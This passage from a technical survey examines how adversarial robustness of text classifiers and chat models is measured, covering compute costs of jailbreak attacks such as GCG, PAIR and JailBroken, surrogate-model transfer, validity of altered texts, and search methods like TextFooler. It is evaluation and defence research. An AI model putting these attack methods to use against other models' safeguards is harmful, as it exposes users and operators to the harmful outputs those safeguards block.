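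The extra computation may not deter anyone. All 1,134 queries to BERT take about 54 trillion operations, which a modern graphics processor can do in seconds. If the attacker queries a model on a company's servers, the company does this computation and the attacker pays whatever the company charges. Someone attacking their own copy pays for the computation but faces no rate limit or monitoring.

### FAR.AI's study of model size

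FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, has studied how the effort an attack requires changes with model size. *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness* (Howe, Zajac and colleagues, July 2024) tested Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The models all learned from the same text by the same procedure, so size was the main difference between them. The researchers turned each model into a classifier for four tasks, including detecting spam and judging film reviews.

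Both attacks added ten tokens to the end of the text, so the size of the change was the same for every model. One attack tried random tokens until it succeeded or ran out of attempts. The other, GCG, used gradients to find promising token replacements, tested a batch of them, kept the best and repeated the process.

Larger models were usually harder to fool, but the trend was weak. Starting from a slightly earlier version of the same model, or from different random settings, could change the results as much as a tenfold difference in size. Comparing one small model with one large one could therefore misrepresent the effect of size.

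A later version, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024), added more tasks, a third attack and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The results were still mixed. With ten GCG iterations on IMDB, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million.

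The researchers measured the attacker's effort in iterations, in operations and as a share of the computation used in pretraining, the model's initial training on a large amount of text. Larger Pythia models took more iterations to break, while Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took similar numbers. In both families, attacking larger models always took more operations.

For Qwen2.5, the last result mostly reflects the extra computation needed to run larger models. The 14-billion-parameter model has 28 times as many parameters as the smallest, so the same number of iterations takes about 28 times as many operations. The larger model therefore takes more computation to attack, but this doesn't show that it resists each attempt better.

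Dividing by pretraining computation removes the effect of size. If N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in pretraining, then:

- pretraining computation ≈ 6 × N × D
- attack computation ≈ N × (2 × tokens in forward passes + 4 × tokens in backward passes)

The computation used by an attack and the computation used in pretraining are both proportional to the number of parameters, N, so N cancels when we divide one by the other. All the Pythia models were pretrained on 300 billion tokens, so a given number of attack iterations uses the same share of pretraining computation at every model size. Howe and colleagues used this relationship to correct the figure for the largest Pythia model after a software bug undercounted its operations.

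This share is less suitable for comparing models with different amounts of pretraining. Howe and colleagues estimate that the smallest Qwen2.5 model saw 18 trillion tokens and the larger ones 10.5 trillion. If an attack takes the same number of iterations on the smallest model as on a larger one, its share of pretraining computation is 42% lower for the smallest. That model would look easier to break only because its developers trained it on more text.

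Within each family, extra attack computation raised the success rate smoothly. Howe and colleagues describe the trend with this formula, where p is the success rate, C is the attack computation, and a and b are fitted to the results:

log₁₀(p / (1 − p)) = a × log₁₀(C) + b

If a is 1, doubling the computation doubles the odds of success. With a smaller a, extra computation helps the attacker less. Larger models often had a smaller a, though not on every task or with every attack. If two models have different values of a, which one is more robust can change as the attacker's budget grows, so it isn't enough to compare the computation needed to reach a single success rate.

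The study also measured the computation used to defend models with adversarial training. For any one model size, when the defender doubled this computation, the attacker needed more computation to keep a 2% success rate, but less than twice as much. The defender did better with larger models, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually gain the advantage if this continues. However, their figure for the attacker's computation covers a single text, and this kind of attacker must repeat the work for every new text, while the defender trains the model only once.

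The two versions differ on one benefit of size. In the first, training on the random-token attack protected models with more than 100 million parameters against GCG much more than it protected smaller models. In the later version, the smaller models gained more. Both versions found that larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to become robust, which is better evidence that size helps.

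### Counting computation for chat models

Ehghaghi and colleagues measure effort this way for chat models. They plot an attack's success rate on harmful requests against the average computation it uses per request. The average includes all the computation used in failed attacks. One summary measure is the computation an attack needs to succeed on half the requests.

Qwen2.5 chat models were compared using two attacks, GCG and JailBroken. JailBroken puts the request into one of eight prepared templates. The table gives the computation needed to reach 50% success, in trillions of operations, and the success rate within ten steps.

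| Attack | Cost, 0.5 billion parameters | Cost, 7 billion parameters | Success rate, smaller model | Success rate, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20.0 | 399.7 | 99% | 73% |
| JailBroken | 8.2 | 22.8 | 99% | 94% |

The computation required rose 20-fold for GCG and 2.8-fold for JailBroken. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that larger size protects much better against GCG than against templates that take little computation. The success rates support this, but the computation figures make the difference look larger than it is. The larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, and each GCG step runs 128 candidate texts through it, so most of the 20-fold increase comes from running the larger model.

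Much of the computation in JailBroken goes to a separate judge model with 8 billion parameters, which checks whether each answer is harmful. The judge uses about the same amount of computation whichever model is under attack, so including it makes the two models' totals more alike. An attacker who reads the answers personally wouldn't need the judge.

Comparing models of the same size avoids most of this problem. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B and SafeRL, a version of it with extra safety training. To reach 50% success, JailBroken needed 21.2 trillion operations against the original and 24.5 trillion against SafeRL. PAIR needed 31.3 trillion against the original and 44.8 trillion against SafeRL. GCG reached 50% against SafeRL with 189 trillion operations, but did not reach it against the original within ten steps.

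At a 50% success rate, JailBroken takes the least effort of these attacks against both models, and it takes more effort against SafeRL than against the original. SafeRL is therefore slightly more robust if attackers choose the attack that takes the least effort. That ranking might not hold at other success rates. With PAIR, the original was more robust at low budgets and SafeRL was more robust at higher ones.

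He and colleagues object to using total computation as the main measure. Outsiders can't calculate it exactly for models whose details are secret, and two attacks with the same total can make very different numbers of queries to the target. They prefer to count queries to the target and report calls to the attacker's own models separately. One attack they tested, ReNeLLM, averaged only 3.9 queries to the target, but it often used another model to rewrite the request many times before sending it.

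An attacker can also run most of the computation on a surrogate model. Ehghaghi and colleagues used GCG on the smallest Qwen2.5 model, then sent the resulting text to Qwen3-8B, which has about 16 times as many parameters. The attack needed few queries to Qwen3-8B and much less computation than running GCG on it directly, but it succeeded on 15% of the requests and never came close to 50%.

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Menon and Cheng, 2026) combines success and query count in one score because each extra query gives the target's operators another chance to notice the attack. A failure scores 0, and a success scores 1 − 0.2 × (K / N)², where K is the number of extra queries and N is the maximum. A success that uses all N extra queries therefore scores 0.8.

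For PAIR, the average scores on three models were 13.6%, 24.8% and 48.0%, four-fifths of the ordinary success rates of 17%, 31% and 60%. Because PAIR ran for all 20 steps each time, every success received the full penalty, so the new score doesn't show which model resisted longer. Menon and Cheng apply the same penalty to GCG, but GCG needs access to the model's internals, and an attacker with that access can run the search on a private copy, where the operators can't detect it.

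## Counting only changes that keep the meaning

The comparisons so far count every changed answer as a mistake, but sometimes a model is right to change its answer. In an example from *TCAB* (2022), a benchmark of attacked texts, an attack replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic", which turned a negative text into a positive one. A classifier that then answers "positive" is correct. Many researchers therefore count an error only if the altered text is a valid adversarial example, meaning that it changes the model's answer but a human reader would still give the original one.

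Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) argue in *Elephant in the Room* that attacking a sentiment classifier would be trivial if changes didn't have to keep the text's meaning, because a program could replace "amazing" with "awful".

### Why a more robust model may receive more damaged texts

TextFooler keeps replacing words until the model makes a mistake or no words are left to try, so it replaces more words when it attacks a more robust model. Each replacement can take the text further from its original meaning. By the time the model changes its answer, the new answer may be reasonable for the altered text, and counting it as an error makes the model look less robust than it is.

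Jin and colleagues' results on AG News fit this explanation. The average similarity score between original and altered texts was 0.76 for WordCNN, 0.63 for WordLSTM and 0.57 for BERT. BERT, whose altered texts scored lowest, was also the hardest of the three to fool on IMDB reviews.

TextFooler's similarity check should prevent such low scores, but it can compare each new text with the previous version instead of the original. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) made the check compare every text with the original. The attack's success rate against BERT fell from 85% to 25% on AG News and from 90% to 49% on Yelp business reviews. Comparing with the previous version therefore protects the meaning least when a model is hard to fool and the attack needs many replacements.

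*Elephant in the Room* compares models more directly. It adjusts six attacks until each classifier's accuracy on Yelp reviews falls to about 90%, 80% or 70%, then compares the altered texts with the originals. At the same accuracy, three of the attacks damaged the text less when the target was a convolutional network than when it was either of two LSTM-based networks. The altered texts shared more words with the originals, had higher similarity scores and read more fluently. All six attacks damaged the text more as they pushed accuracy lower. These are automatic scores, though, and the convolutional network wasn't always the easier target. On the shorter Yelp reviews, TextFooler couldn't push that network's accuracy below about 87%.

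### How validity can reverse a ranking

If people check a sample of the texts that fooled each model, researchers can correct the success rates:

valid success rate = raw success rate × share of successes that are valid

Suppose an attack gives these results:

| | Raw success rate | Share that are valid | Valid success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 80% | 56% |
| Model B | 80% | 50% | 40% |

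For every 100 texts that each model originally got right, the attack caused 56 real errors in Model A and 40 in Model B, so Model B ranks as more robust, although the raw success rates favor Model A. Model B ranks higher whenever less than 70% of the successes against it are valid, since 70% of the 80% raw success rate against Model B is 56%, which equals Model A's rate of real errors.

This correction requires measuring validity separately for each model. Applying one model's validity figure to both would multiply both success rates by the same number, which can't change their order.

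### What has to stay the same

Morris and colleagues list four constraints that an attacker may have to meet and illustrate them with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

- Semantics: the meaning stays the same. Changing "summer's" to "winter's" breaks this constraint.
- Grammaticality: the change adds no grammatical errors, such as "Shall I compares thee".
- Overlap: most of the characters stay the same, which rules out heavy misspelling such as "5umm3r's".
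- Non-suspicion: readers don't suspect that anyone has altered the text. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning but doesn't sound like Shakespeare.

Not every attacker needs all four. Someone submitting a plagiarised paper needs correct grammar, while someone sharing an illegal copy of a document may not care whether readers notice the changes.

A change can keep the meaning of a text but change the right answer. If the task is to distinguish modern from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" can do this. An attack can also damage the meaning without affecting the right answer. In one of Morris and colleagues' examples, a reviewer credits a film with "some clever bits" but finds it "only partly satisfying". TextFooler changed "bits" to "smithereens", and BERT switched its label from negative to positive. The new phrase makes little sense, but the review is still negative,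 so BERT's new label is wrong.

### How people judge the altered texts

Morris and colleagues asked people whether the changes preserved the original meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They proposed requiring an average of at least 4 ("agree"). Texts from TextFooler averaged 3.28, and texts from a genetic attack averaged 2.70. These ratings don't show which model received the more damaged texts, because TextFooler targeted BERT and the genetic attack targeted an LSTM.

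The wording of the question affects how people judge a change. Morris and colleagues warn that people tend to call two texts "similar" when they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ. Hauser and colleagues therefore highlighted each replaced word in a short fragment of text and asked whether the change preserved the fragment's meaning. They collected ratings for 100 replacements from each of four attacks and counted a replacement as acceptable if its average rating was at least 5 out of 7 ("somewhat agree"). 24% of TextFooler's replacements met this standard, as did 13% of PWWS's, 7% of BERT-Attack's and 3% of BAE's.

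Hauser and colleagues call an attack valid only if all its replacements are acceptable. Write v for the share of acceptable replacements and p(i) for the share of successful attacks that replaced exactly i words. Their estimate is then:

share of valid attacks ≈ p(1) × v + p(2) × v² + p(3) × v³ + …

With v at 24%, an attack that replaces one word has a 24% chance of being valid. The chance falls to 5.8% for two words and 1.4% for three. Hauser and colleagues estimate that, across the four attacks, the share of successes that were valid ranged from about 1% for BAE to about 4% for TextFooler.

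The formula assumes that whether one replacement is acceptable doesn't depend on the others in the same text. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't true, but argue that their estimate is probably too high, partly because readers are less likely to accept several changes together than each one separately. The estimate could also be too low. If 100 attacks each replaced three words, and 24% of all the replacements were acceptable, the formula would predict one or two valid attacks. There could be 24 if the acceptable replacements were all in the same 24 texts, perhaps because some texts contain more words with good synonyms.

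The same assumption limits the formula's use in comparing two models. With v at 24%, the formula gives a validity of 5.8% for a model that the attack fools with two replacements and 0.3% for one that needs four. If v is the same for both, the more robust model always gets the lower figure, so researchers can't use the formula to test for that bias.

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, tested more directly whether the right answer had changed. They showed 378 people original and altered reviews and asked whether each was positive or negative. Across nine attacks, people gave the original label to 71.9% of the altered reviews, compared with 88.8% of unaltered ones. For BAE and another attack, CLARE, the figure was 55.4%, only slightly better than guessing. For TextFooler it was 85.9%, not significantly different from the figure for unaltered reviews.

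About 4% of TextFooler's successes count as valid by the standard of Hauser and colleagues, but in another study people labelled its altered texts correctly nearly as often as the originals. The two studies used different texts, but the results probably differ mainly because the studies defined validity differently. People in the second study rated TextFooler's texts only 2.47 out of 4 for preserving the meaning, even though they could usually still tell whether the review was positive. The label is the better test of whether a sentiment classifier was wrong. The 96% to 99% estimate doesn't mean that the classifier was right to change its answer in nearly all these cases.

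Dyrmishi and colleagues' results also weaken the argument that more robust models receive more invalid texts. Reviews with more replaced words preserved less of the meaning, but the researchers found no link between the number of replaced words and whether people chose the original label. Extra replacements may therefore make a text stranger without making the model's new answer more reasonable. All the texts had at most 50 words and came from a task with only two answers, so this may not hold for longer texts or harder tasks.

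On a harder task, people did worse on texts that TextFooler had altered. Raman, Maini and colleagues (2023), in *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust*, gave machine learning graduate students 250 yes-or-no questions, each with a passage containing the answer. About a third were unaltered, and the rest had been altered and had fooled the researchers' model. The students answered 85% of the unaltered questions correctly and 74% of the altered ones, and their average confidence fell from 90% to 75%. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because only about 80 questions were unaltered.

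Raman and colleagues conclude that accuracy under attack understates their model's robustness. They are probably right, but that doesn't establish how much more robust the model is than others. Under TextFooler, the model kept 52.2% accuracy on this task, compared with 28.2% for the same network after ordinary training. Discarding invalid texts would probably raise both figures. People rated only texts that had fooled the more robust model, so we can't tell whether the 24-point gap would grow or shrink.

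### Filtering afterwards or constraining the search

Discarding invalid texts after the attack can make a model look more robust than it is, because TextFooler stops searching for better changes to a text once it has fooled the model. In the "smithereens" example, Morris and colleagues ran the attack again with stricter rules about meaning, and it fooled BERT by changing "bits" to "traits" instead. Discarding the first text without rerunning the attack would have made BERT look safe on this review.

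This affects the earlier comparison of Models A and B. For every 100 texts, filtering discards 14 successes against Model A and 40 against Model B. Suppose a stricter attack could find a valid change for a share r of those texts, with the same r for both models. Their valid success rates, in percent, would then be:

- Model A: 56 + 14r
- Model B: 40 + 40r

The two are equal when r is about 62%. Model B is still more robust after the correction if r is lower, but if r is higher, Model A is more robust, as it was by raw success rate. Filtering alone can't determine the ranking because it treats r as zero.

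To build the stricter attack, Morris and colleagues kept TextFooler's search but raised the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9. They also required a sentence similarity of at least 0.98, measured with a different sentence encoder, and added a grammar checker. They chose the two thresholds by asking people which changes preserved the meaning. The table shows how these stricter requirements affected attacks on BERT.

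| Texts | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, stricter attack | Success rate, TextFooler | Success rate, stricter attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

The altered texts now met the proposed minimum rating on two of the three collections and nearly met it on the third. Success rates fell from over 80% to under 20%, and they fell similarly on two collections of sentence pairs. The limit on word similarity made the most difference. Without it, the attack succeeded on 87.1% of the IMDB reviews, even with the other two checks.

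In a random sample of ten attempts on film reviews, TextFooler fooled BERT nine times and the stricter attack once. This suggests that r is low, but ten attempts are too few to estimate it well. The stricter attack also misses some valid changes. Hauser and colleagues point out that people accepted some replacements with scores below these thresholds. A constrained search can therefore undercount a model's weaknesses too, though it continues after rejecting a bad replacement.

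Hauser and colleagues attacked an ordinary BERT and a version with extra training on texts in which some words had been swapped for similar ones. Their results show how stricter rules affect the comparison between the two models. The table gives the attacks' success rates on AG News.

| Minimum word similarity | Minimum sentence similarity | Ordinary BERT | BERT with extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
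| 0.5 | 0.88, compared with the previous version | 85.0% | 52.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.88, compared with the original | 25.0% | 16.1% |
| 0.7 | 0.85, compared with the original | 22.5% | 10.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.90, compared with the original | 11.6% | 7.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.90, compared with the original | 7.5% | 4.5% |

The gap shrinks from 33 percentage points to 3, but the specially trained model stays ahead in every row. The success rate against it is between about half and two-thirds of the rate against the ordinary model. The order on Yelp is also the same under every rule. So stricter rules don't always change which model is ahead, even when they remove most of the successful attacks. But this case favours the extra training, because its replacement words came from the same kind of embeddings that TextFooler uses.

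### Mistakes in similarity scores

A constrained search needs an automatic measure of meaning, and the measure can be wrong. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) shows that an attack may then count the measure's mistake as the classifier's. In one example, the classifier predicted that "Two men are sitting down" followed from "Two bearded men sit side by side". The attack changed the first sentence to "Two women are standing down", and the classifier correctly no longer predicted that it followed. But the Universal Sentence Encoder still gave the old and new texts a high similarity score, so the attack would count the correct answer as an error.

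To compare similarity measures, Morris attacks them directly. For a minimum similarity score t, the method calculates two quantities:

- F(t) = the share of texts on which an attack using synonyms fools the classifier while keeping the similarity score at or above t
- S(t) = the share of texts on which an attack can replace at least three words with their opposites while keeping the similarity score at or above t

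Plotting F against S as t falls gives a constraint robustness curve. A good measure accepts many synonym attacks before it accepts texts full of opposites. The area under the curve, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, summarises how well the measure does this.

Morris compared the Universal Sentence Encoder with BERTScore, which matches words between two texts using BERT's representations of them. The encoder had the larger area in all nine combinations of three classifiers and three datasets, but the difference varied a lot. When the classifier was BERT, the encoder's area was 0.730 and BERTScore's was 0.590 on SNLI's sentence pairs, but on film reviews they were 0.383 and 0.382. With only 100 texts per attack, a difference of 0.001 is too small to be meaningful.

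The method also assumes that the synonym attacks keep the meaning. Morris took the synonyms from WordNet, the same database that PWWS uses, and people accepted only 13% of PWWS's replacements. Morris also rejected words that were unlikely in context, so these synonyms may have been better than PWWS's. But if many of them were still poor, a measure could get a larger area partly by accepting bad replacements.

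Researchers still treat high scores as good evidence that the meaning hasn't changed. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), a study of attacks on language models that review scientific papers, describes BERTScores above 0.97 as "near-perfect semantic preservation". The attacks mostly changed characters or punctuation, so readers probably could still understand the papers, but the score alone doesn't show that they could.

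High scores from sentence encoders aren't enough to show that a change keeps the meaning, either. BAE requires a sentence similarity of at least 0.936, the strictest limit among the four attacks Hauser and colleagues tested, yet people accepted fewer of its replacements than of any other attack's. BAE uses a language model to find words that fit the context, and "good" and "bad" often fit equally well. When Hauser and colleagues also required each replacement to have a word similarity of at least 0.5, BAE's success rate on AG News fell from 14.3% to 0.3%, and PWWS's fell from 65.0% to 16.4%.

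Similarity scores are still informative. Hauser and colleagues found that people were much more likely to accept replacements with high word or sentence scores. But it is hard to choose one threshold for every text. Replacing a single word lowers the score of a long text less than that of a short one, as Morris notes, so the same threshold is more lenient for long texts.

### Using the size of the change instead

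Some valid texts get low similarity scores. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, point out that a similarity filter may reject a text with a few typos, although people can read it easily and real users often write such texts. Their toolkit, RobTest, instead uses the size of the change as a rough guide to validity. It measures a model's accuracy at several sizes of change and gives more weight to the smaller ones.

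To test this idea, three people judged whether altered film reviews kept both the original label and the meaning of the words that determined it. The table shows the share they judged valid, with each share based on 50 texts. Size is the share of characters changed in typo attacks and the share of words changed in the other two attacks. Inflection changes a word's form, such as from "watch" to "watched".

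| Size of change | Typos | Synonyms | Inflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96% | 44% | 100% |
| 10% | 94% | 32% | 100% |
| 30% | 26% | 20% | 100% |
| 50% | 6% | 14% | 98% |
| 80% | 2% | 14% | 98% |

In the study by Chen and colleagues, larger changes were usually less valid, unlike in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues. The definitions of validity may explain much of the difference, since Chen and colleagues required changes to keep the meaning as well as the label.

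RobTest combines the accuracies into one score. If θ₁ is the accuracy at the largest size, θ₂ the accuracy at the next largest, and so on, then:

- V₁ = θ₁
- Vₜ = β × Vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β) × θₜ

The last V is the final score. Chen and colleagues set β to 0.5, so accuracy at the smallest size counts for half the score, accuracy at the next smallest for a quarter, and so on. In this formula, a smaller β puts less emphasis on heavily altered texts, although they write that it puts more.

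The weighting is useful when the ranking of two models reverses at large perturbation sizes. The next table shows the accuracy of two versions of RoBERTa on film reviews under an attack that could add typos, at five of the seven sizes used in the final score. A review counted as correct only if the model classified every altered version correctly.

| Size of change | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
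|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66.3% | 73.6% |
| 10% | 45.0% | 54.3% |
| 30% | 18.8% | 22.4% |
| 50% | 7.3% | 7.2% |
| 60% | 5.8% | 4.0% |
| Final score | 49.8 | 56.8 |

RoBERTa-base is slightly ahead once typos affect half the characters, but people judged only 6% of such texts valid. The final score rightly gives these texts little weight, and RoBERTa-large leads by seven points.

But how often changes of a given size are valid depends on the attack. People judged 98% of texts valid when an inflection attack had changed half the words, but only 44% when a synonym attack had changed one word in twenty. RobTest gives the small synonym changes the most weight, although more than half of them are invalid. It also treats changes of the same size as equally valid for both models. If an attack had to use stranger synonyms to fool the more robust model, the score wouldn't reflect this.

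### Language models as judges of meaning

Researchers now also ask language models whether two texts mean the same thing. *perturber* (2026), which describes a service for rewording texts, used Llama-3.3-70B to judge 313 pairs. To check that the judge wasn't just approving texts that had hardly changed, the researchers measured edit distance, the number of character changes needed to turn one text into the other, adjusted for length. Edit distance can show that the wording changed, but not that the judge was right about the meaning.

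Human ratings are a better test. *D-Judge* (2026), a paper on defending chat models, describes a check that accepts a rewritten answer only if a language model finds that the original and the rewrite each follow from the other. Such a check should reject the change from sitting men to standing women. When the researchers compared it with human judgements of 100 rewritten answers, people agreed with 90% of its acceptances, and it matched their judgements better than embedding similarity did. But they were judging whether chat answers gave the same amount of usable information, so the check might do better or worse on reviews.

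Language model judges can also be fooled. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested ten of them and found that no model family was robust to every attack. This matters most if the judge is used during the search. An attack that tries thousands of texts and keeps only those the judge approves will tend to find the judge's mistakes as well as the classifier's. Using the judge only after the attack avoids this, but if the judge then rejects the text, the classifier may still have a real weakness that the attack missed.

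Researchers can reduce both problems by limiting the search with one measure and asking people to check the results, as Morris and colleagues did. Comparing two models would require people to rate texts that fooled each one. With 100 rated texts per model, a validity rate near 50% is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, precise enough to detect a difference as large as the one between Models A and B.

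## Whether the size of the change describes the model or the search

If an attack replaces three words to fool one model and two to fool another, the first model looks more robust. But an attack stops at a change that works, which may not be the smallest one. For each text:

words replaced = smallest successful perturbation + extra words that a better search would have avoided

The smallest successful perturbation depends on the model and the permitted replacements, but the number of extra words also depends on how well the attack searches that model. If the attack searches one model less well than another, the first looks more robust than it is. Success rates have the same problem, because a poor search fails on some texts where a better one would succeed. Scionis and colleagues point out that a high after-attack accuracy can mean either a strong model or a weak attack, and that AutoAttack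 gives no way to tell which.

### How a greedy search misses a smaller change

TextFooler ranks words by the effect of deleting each one separately, then replaces them in that order. Suppose a review calls a film "clever" and "inventive", and praises its "superb" acting, "warm" humour and "lovely" music. The model treats "clever" and "inventive" as near duplicates, so deleting one changes the score little while the other remains. The table shows the model's score for the positive label. The label flips when the score falls below 0.5.

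| Words replaced | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| superb | 0.74 |
| superb, warm | 0.60 |
| superb, warm, lovely | 0.48 |
| clever | 0.88 |
| inventive | 0.87 |
| clever, inventive | 0.45 |

TextFooler replaces "superb", then "warm" and "lovely", and stops after three words. Replacing "clever" and "inventive" would have been enough, but neither word looks important by itself. If a second model weighs every word separately, the same search may well find its smallest change. If that is also two words, the attack changes three words for one model and two for the other, although the models are equally robust on this review.

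Testing every combination of word substitutions would avoid the mistake, but there are too many. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) gives the number of altered versions of a text as (T + 1)^W − 1, where W is the number of words and T is the number of alternatives for each word. A 20-word review with five alternatives per word has about 3.7 quadrillion altered versions.

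### Changing only the search

Jin and colleagues reported that TextFooler had a higher success rate than an earlier genetic attack, which keeps a population of altered texts and repeatedly combines the most promising ones. The two attacks also had different rules about which replacements were acceptable, so the comparison didn't show whether TextFooler searched better or just had looser rules.

Morris and colleagues separated the two explanations by running both searches under the same rules against BERT on 1,000 short film reviews. They did this once with TextFooler's rules and once with stricter rules they had developed to preserve the meaning.

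| Rules | Search | Success rate | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | Greedy | 91.1% | 18.9% | 77 |
| TextFooler's | Genetic | 95.0% | 17.2% | 3,226 |
| Stricter | Greedy | 10.6% | 11.1% | 27 |
| Stricter | Genetic | 12.0% | 11.0% | 4,432 |

The genetic search did better than TextFooler under both sets of rules, which reverses the published order. TextFooler's earlier lead came from looser rules. However, the genetic search used over 40 times as many queries in one case and over 160 times as many in the other.

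Under TextFooler's rules, the greedy search failed on 8.9% of the reviews and the genetic search on 5.0%. So a successful change existed for at least 44% of the reviews where the greedy search failed. A researcher who attacks two models with TextFooler alone can't tell how often it missed such a change for each model.

Yoo and colleagues compared more searches and found that the choice of search matters most when the attacker has many possible replacements. With replacements from the HowNet dictionary, TextFooler's search fooled BERT on 53.6% of the short film reviews, a genetic search on 80.0%, and a beam search, which keeps the eight best partly altered texts at each step, on 81.2%. With a more restrictive list, the same searches fooled it on 17.0%, 21.8% and 21.8%.

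Yoo and colleagues also concluded that genetic search often does worse than simple greedy search. The greedy search that beat it on Yelp reviews retests every remaining word after each replacement, while TextFooler's ranks the words only once. Genetic search beat TextFooler's version in five of six tests against BERT on Yelp and the short film reviews, so the conclusion does not necessarily contradict Morris and colleagues.

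These experiments show that a search can miss a lot, but this distorts a comparison of two models only if the search misses more on one of them. Evidence on this comes from Yang and colleagues, who ran three attacks on the same two models, using IMDB reviews and the same permitted replacements. One attack, SemPSO, moves a population of altered texts towards the best ones found so far. Another, their own PDP, keeps several partly altered texts and looks ahead to choose which word to change next.

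| Attack | Words changed, BiLSTM | Words changed, BERT | Success rate, BiLSTM | Success rate, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 6.78% | 8.47% | 85.4% | 71.4% |
| SemPSO | 4.58% | 4.31% | 94.7% | 87.1% |
| PDP | 3.11% | 2.87% | 98.9% | 89.9% |

TextFooler had to change more words for BERT than for the BiLSTM, while the other two attacks had to change fewer. Ranking the models by words changed therefore gives a different order depending on the attack. All three attacks succeeded less often against BERT, but the gap ranges from 14 percentage points under TextFooler to 9 under PDP.

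Each attack's average covers only the reviews it broke, so the averages are over different reviews, but this can't explain most of TextFooler's high figures. PDP broke 899 reviews for BERT with an average change of 2.87%. Even if all those changes had been made to the 714 reviews that TextFooler broke, the average would be only 3.6%, compared with TextFooler's 8.47%. TextFooler never found a smaller change than PDP on any review, so more than half of its average for BERT comes from unnecessary replacements. For the BiLSTM, the same calculation gives a share of at least 47%.

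A better search may matter less when the rules on replacements are strict. In *Don't Search for a Search Method*, Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) found that a more elaborate optimisation method brought no improvement under strict rules and only a slight one under loose rules. Simple heuristics that picked replacements without querying the model often succeeded too. The researchers concluded that the usual tests are too easy and their constraints too strict for meaningful research on search methods. When few replacements are allowed, there are fewer successful attacks for a poor search to miss. Under the stricter rules of Morris and colleagues, the genetic search gained only 1.4 points, which fits this pattern in absolute terms.

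### When confidence scores mislead the search

A developer can make a model look much more robust without changing any of its answers. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, did this by rescaling its confidence scores. A classifier first calculates a raw number l for each label, then turns these numbers into scores:

score of label c = exp(l_c / T) / the sum of exp(l_i / T) over all labels i

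T, the temperature, is normally 1. Changing it never changes which label has the highest score, but a very low temperature pushes that score close to 1. Suppose the raw numbers for two labels are 3 and 1, and replacing a word reduces the gap between them from 2 to 1.5. At T = 1, the top score falls from 0.88 to 0.82, so an attack can detect that the replacement helped. At T = 0.01, the top score is so close to 1 both before and after the replacement that a computer stores it as exactly 1, and the attack can't detect any change. The voting version of SAFER hindered TextFooler in a similar way.

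On short film reviews, a DeBERTa classifier kept 17.8% accuracy under the TextFooler attack. With a lower temperature, it kept 54.4%, although lowering the temperature does not change its answer to any text.

Raina and colleagues then chose a temperature that made the scores match the model's accuracy on ordinary texts again. They attacked this recalibrated copy and tested the overconfident model on the resulting texts. Its accuracy fell back to 17.8%, so the apparent gain of 37 points came entirely from the search.

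Developers can cause this by accident. DDi-AT, a form of adversarial training, made the classifier extremely confident and seemed to raise its accuracy under TextFooler to 56.5%, but recalibration reduced that accuracy to 18.4%. A step that rescales the gradients during training caused the effect. Adding the same step to another training method raised accuracy from 19.9% to 58.0%, and recalibration reduced it to 17.7%.

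Recalibration needs the raw numbers, which an outside attacker may not have. Extreme scores could therefore hinder some real attackers who rely on the scores. This protection depends on what the service reveals, though, and an attacker could still build texts against another model. Raina and colleagues found that such texts lowered DDi-AT's accuracy, but less than recalibration did.

Some improvements remain when both models are recalibrated. In one such comparison, training a DeBERTa classifier at a temperature of 200 raised its accuracy under TextFooler from 18.8% to 26.8%. Researchers comparing two text classifiers can likewise recalibrate both to find out whether a lead depends on how the models express confidence.

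### Measuring how good the search is

Researchers can reduce the problem by running several attacks on each model and keeping the smallest successful change for each input. The resulting robustness curve is called the attack frontier. For an input x and a pool of attacks:

d_best(x) = the smallest d_a(x) of any attack a in the pool

where d_a(x) is the size of the change that attack a found. The frontier is the lowest curve that the pool can produce, so it is the pool's best estimate of the model's real curve.

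Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, use the frontier to score individual attacks. Scionis and colleagues call the score the Attack Optimality Index, or AOI. Write c for the model's clean accuracy and ε₀ for the size at which the frontier reaches zero. Then:

AOI(a) = (c × ε₀ − area under a's curve) / (c × ε₀ − area under the frontier)

Both areas run from 0 to ε₀. If an attack never succeeded, its curve would stay at c and enclose an area of c × ε₀. The index is therefore the share of the frontier's reduction in area that one attack achieves by itself. Suppose a model gets four texts right, and two attacks fool it with these numbers of replaced words:

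| Text | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Attack 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Frontier | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3.0 |

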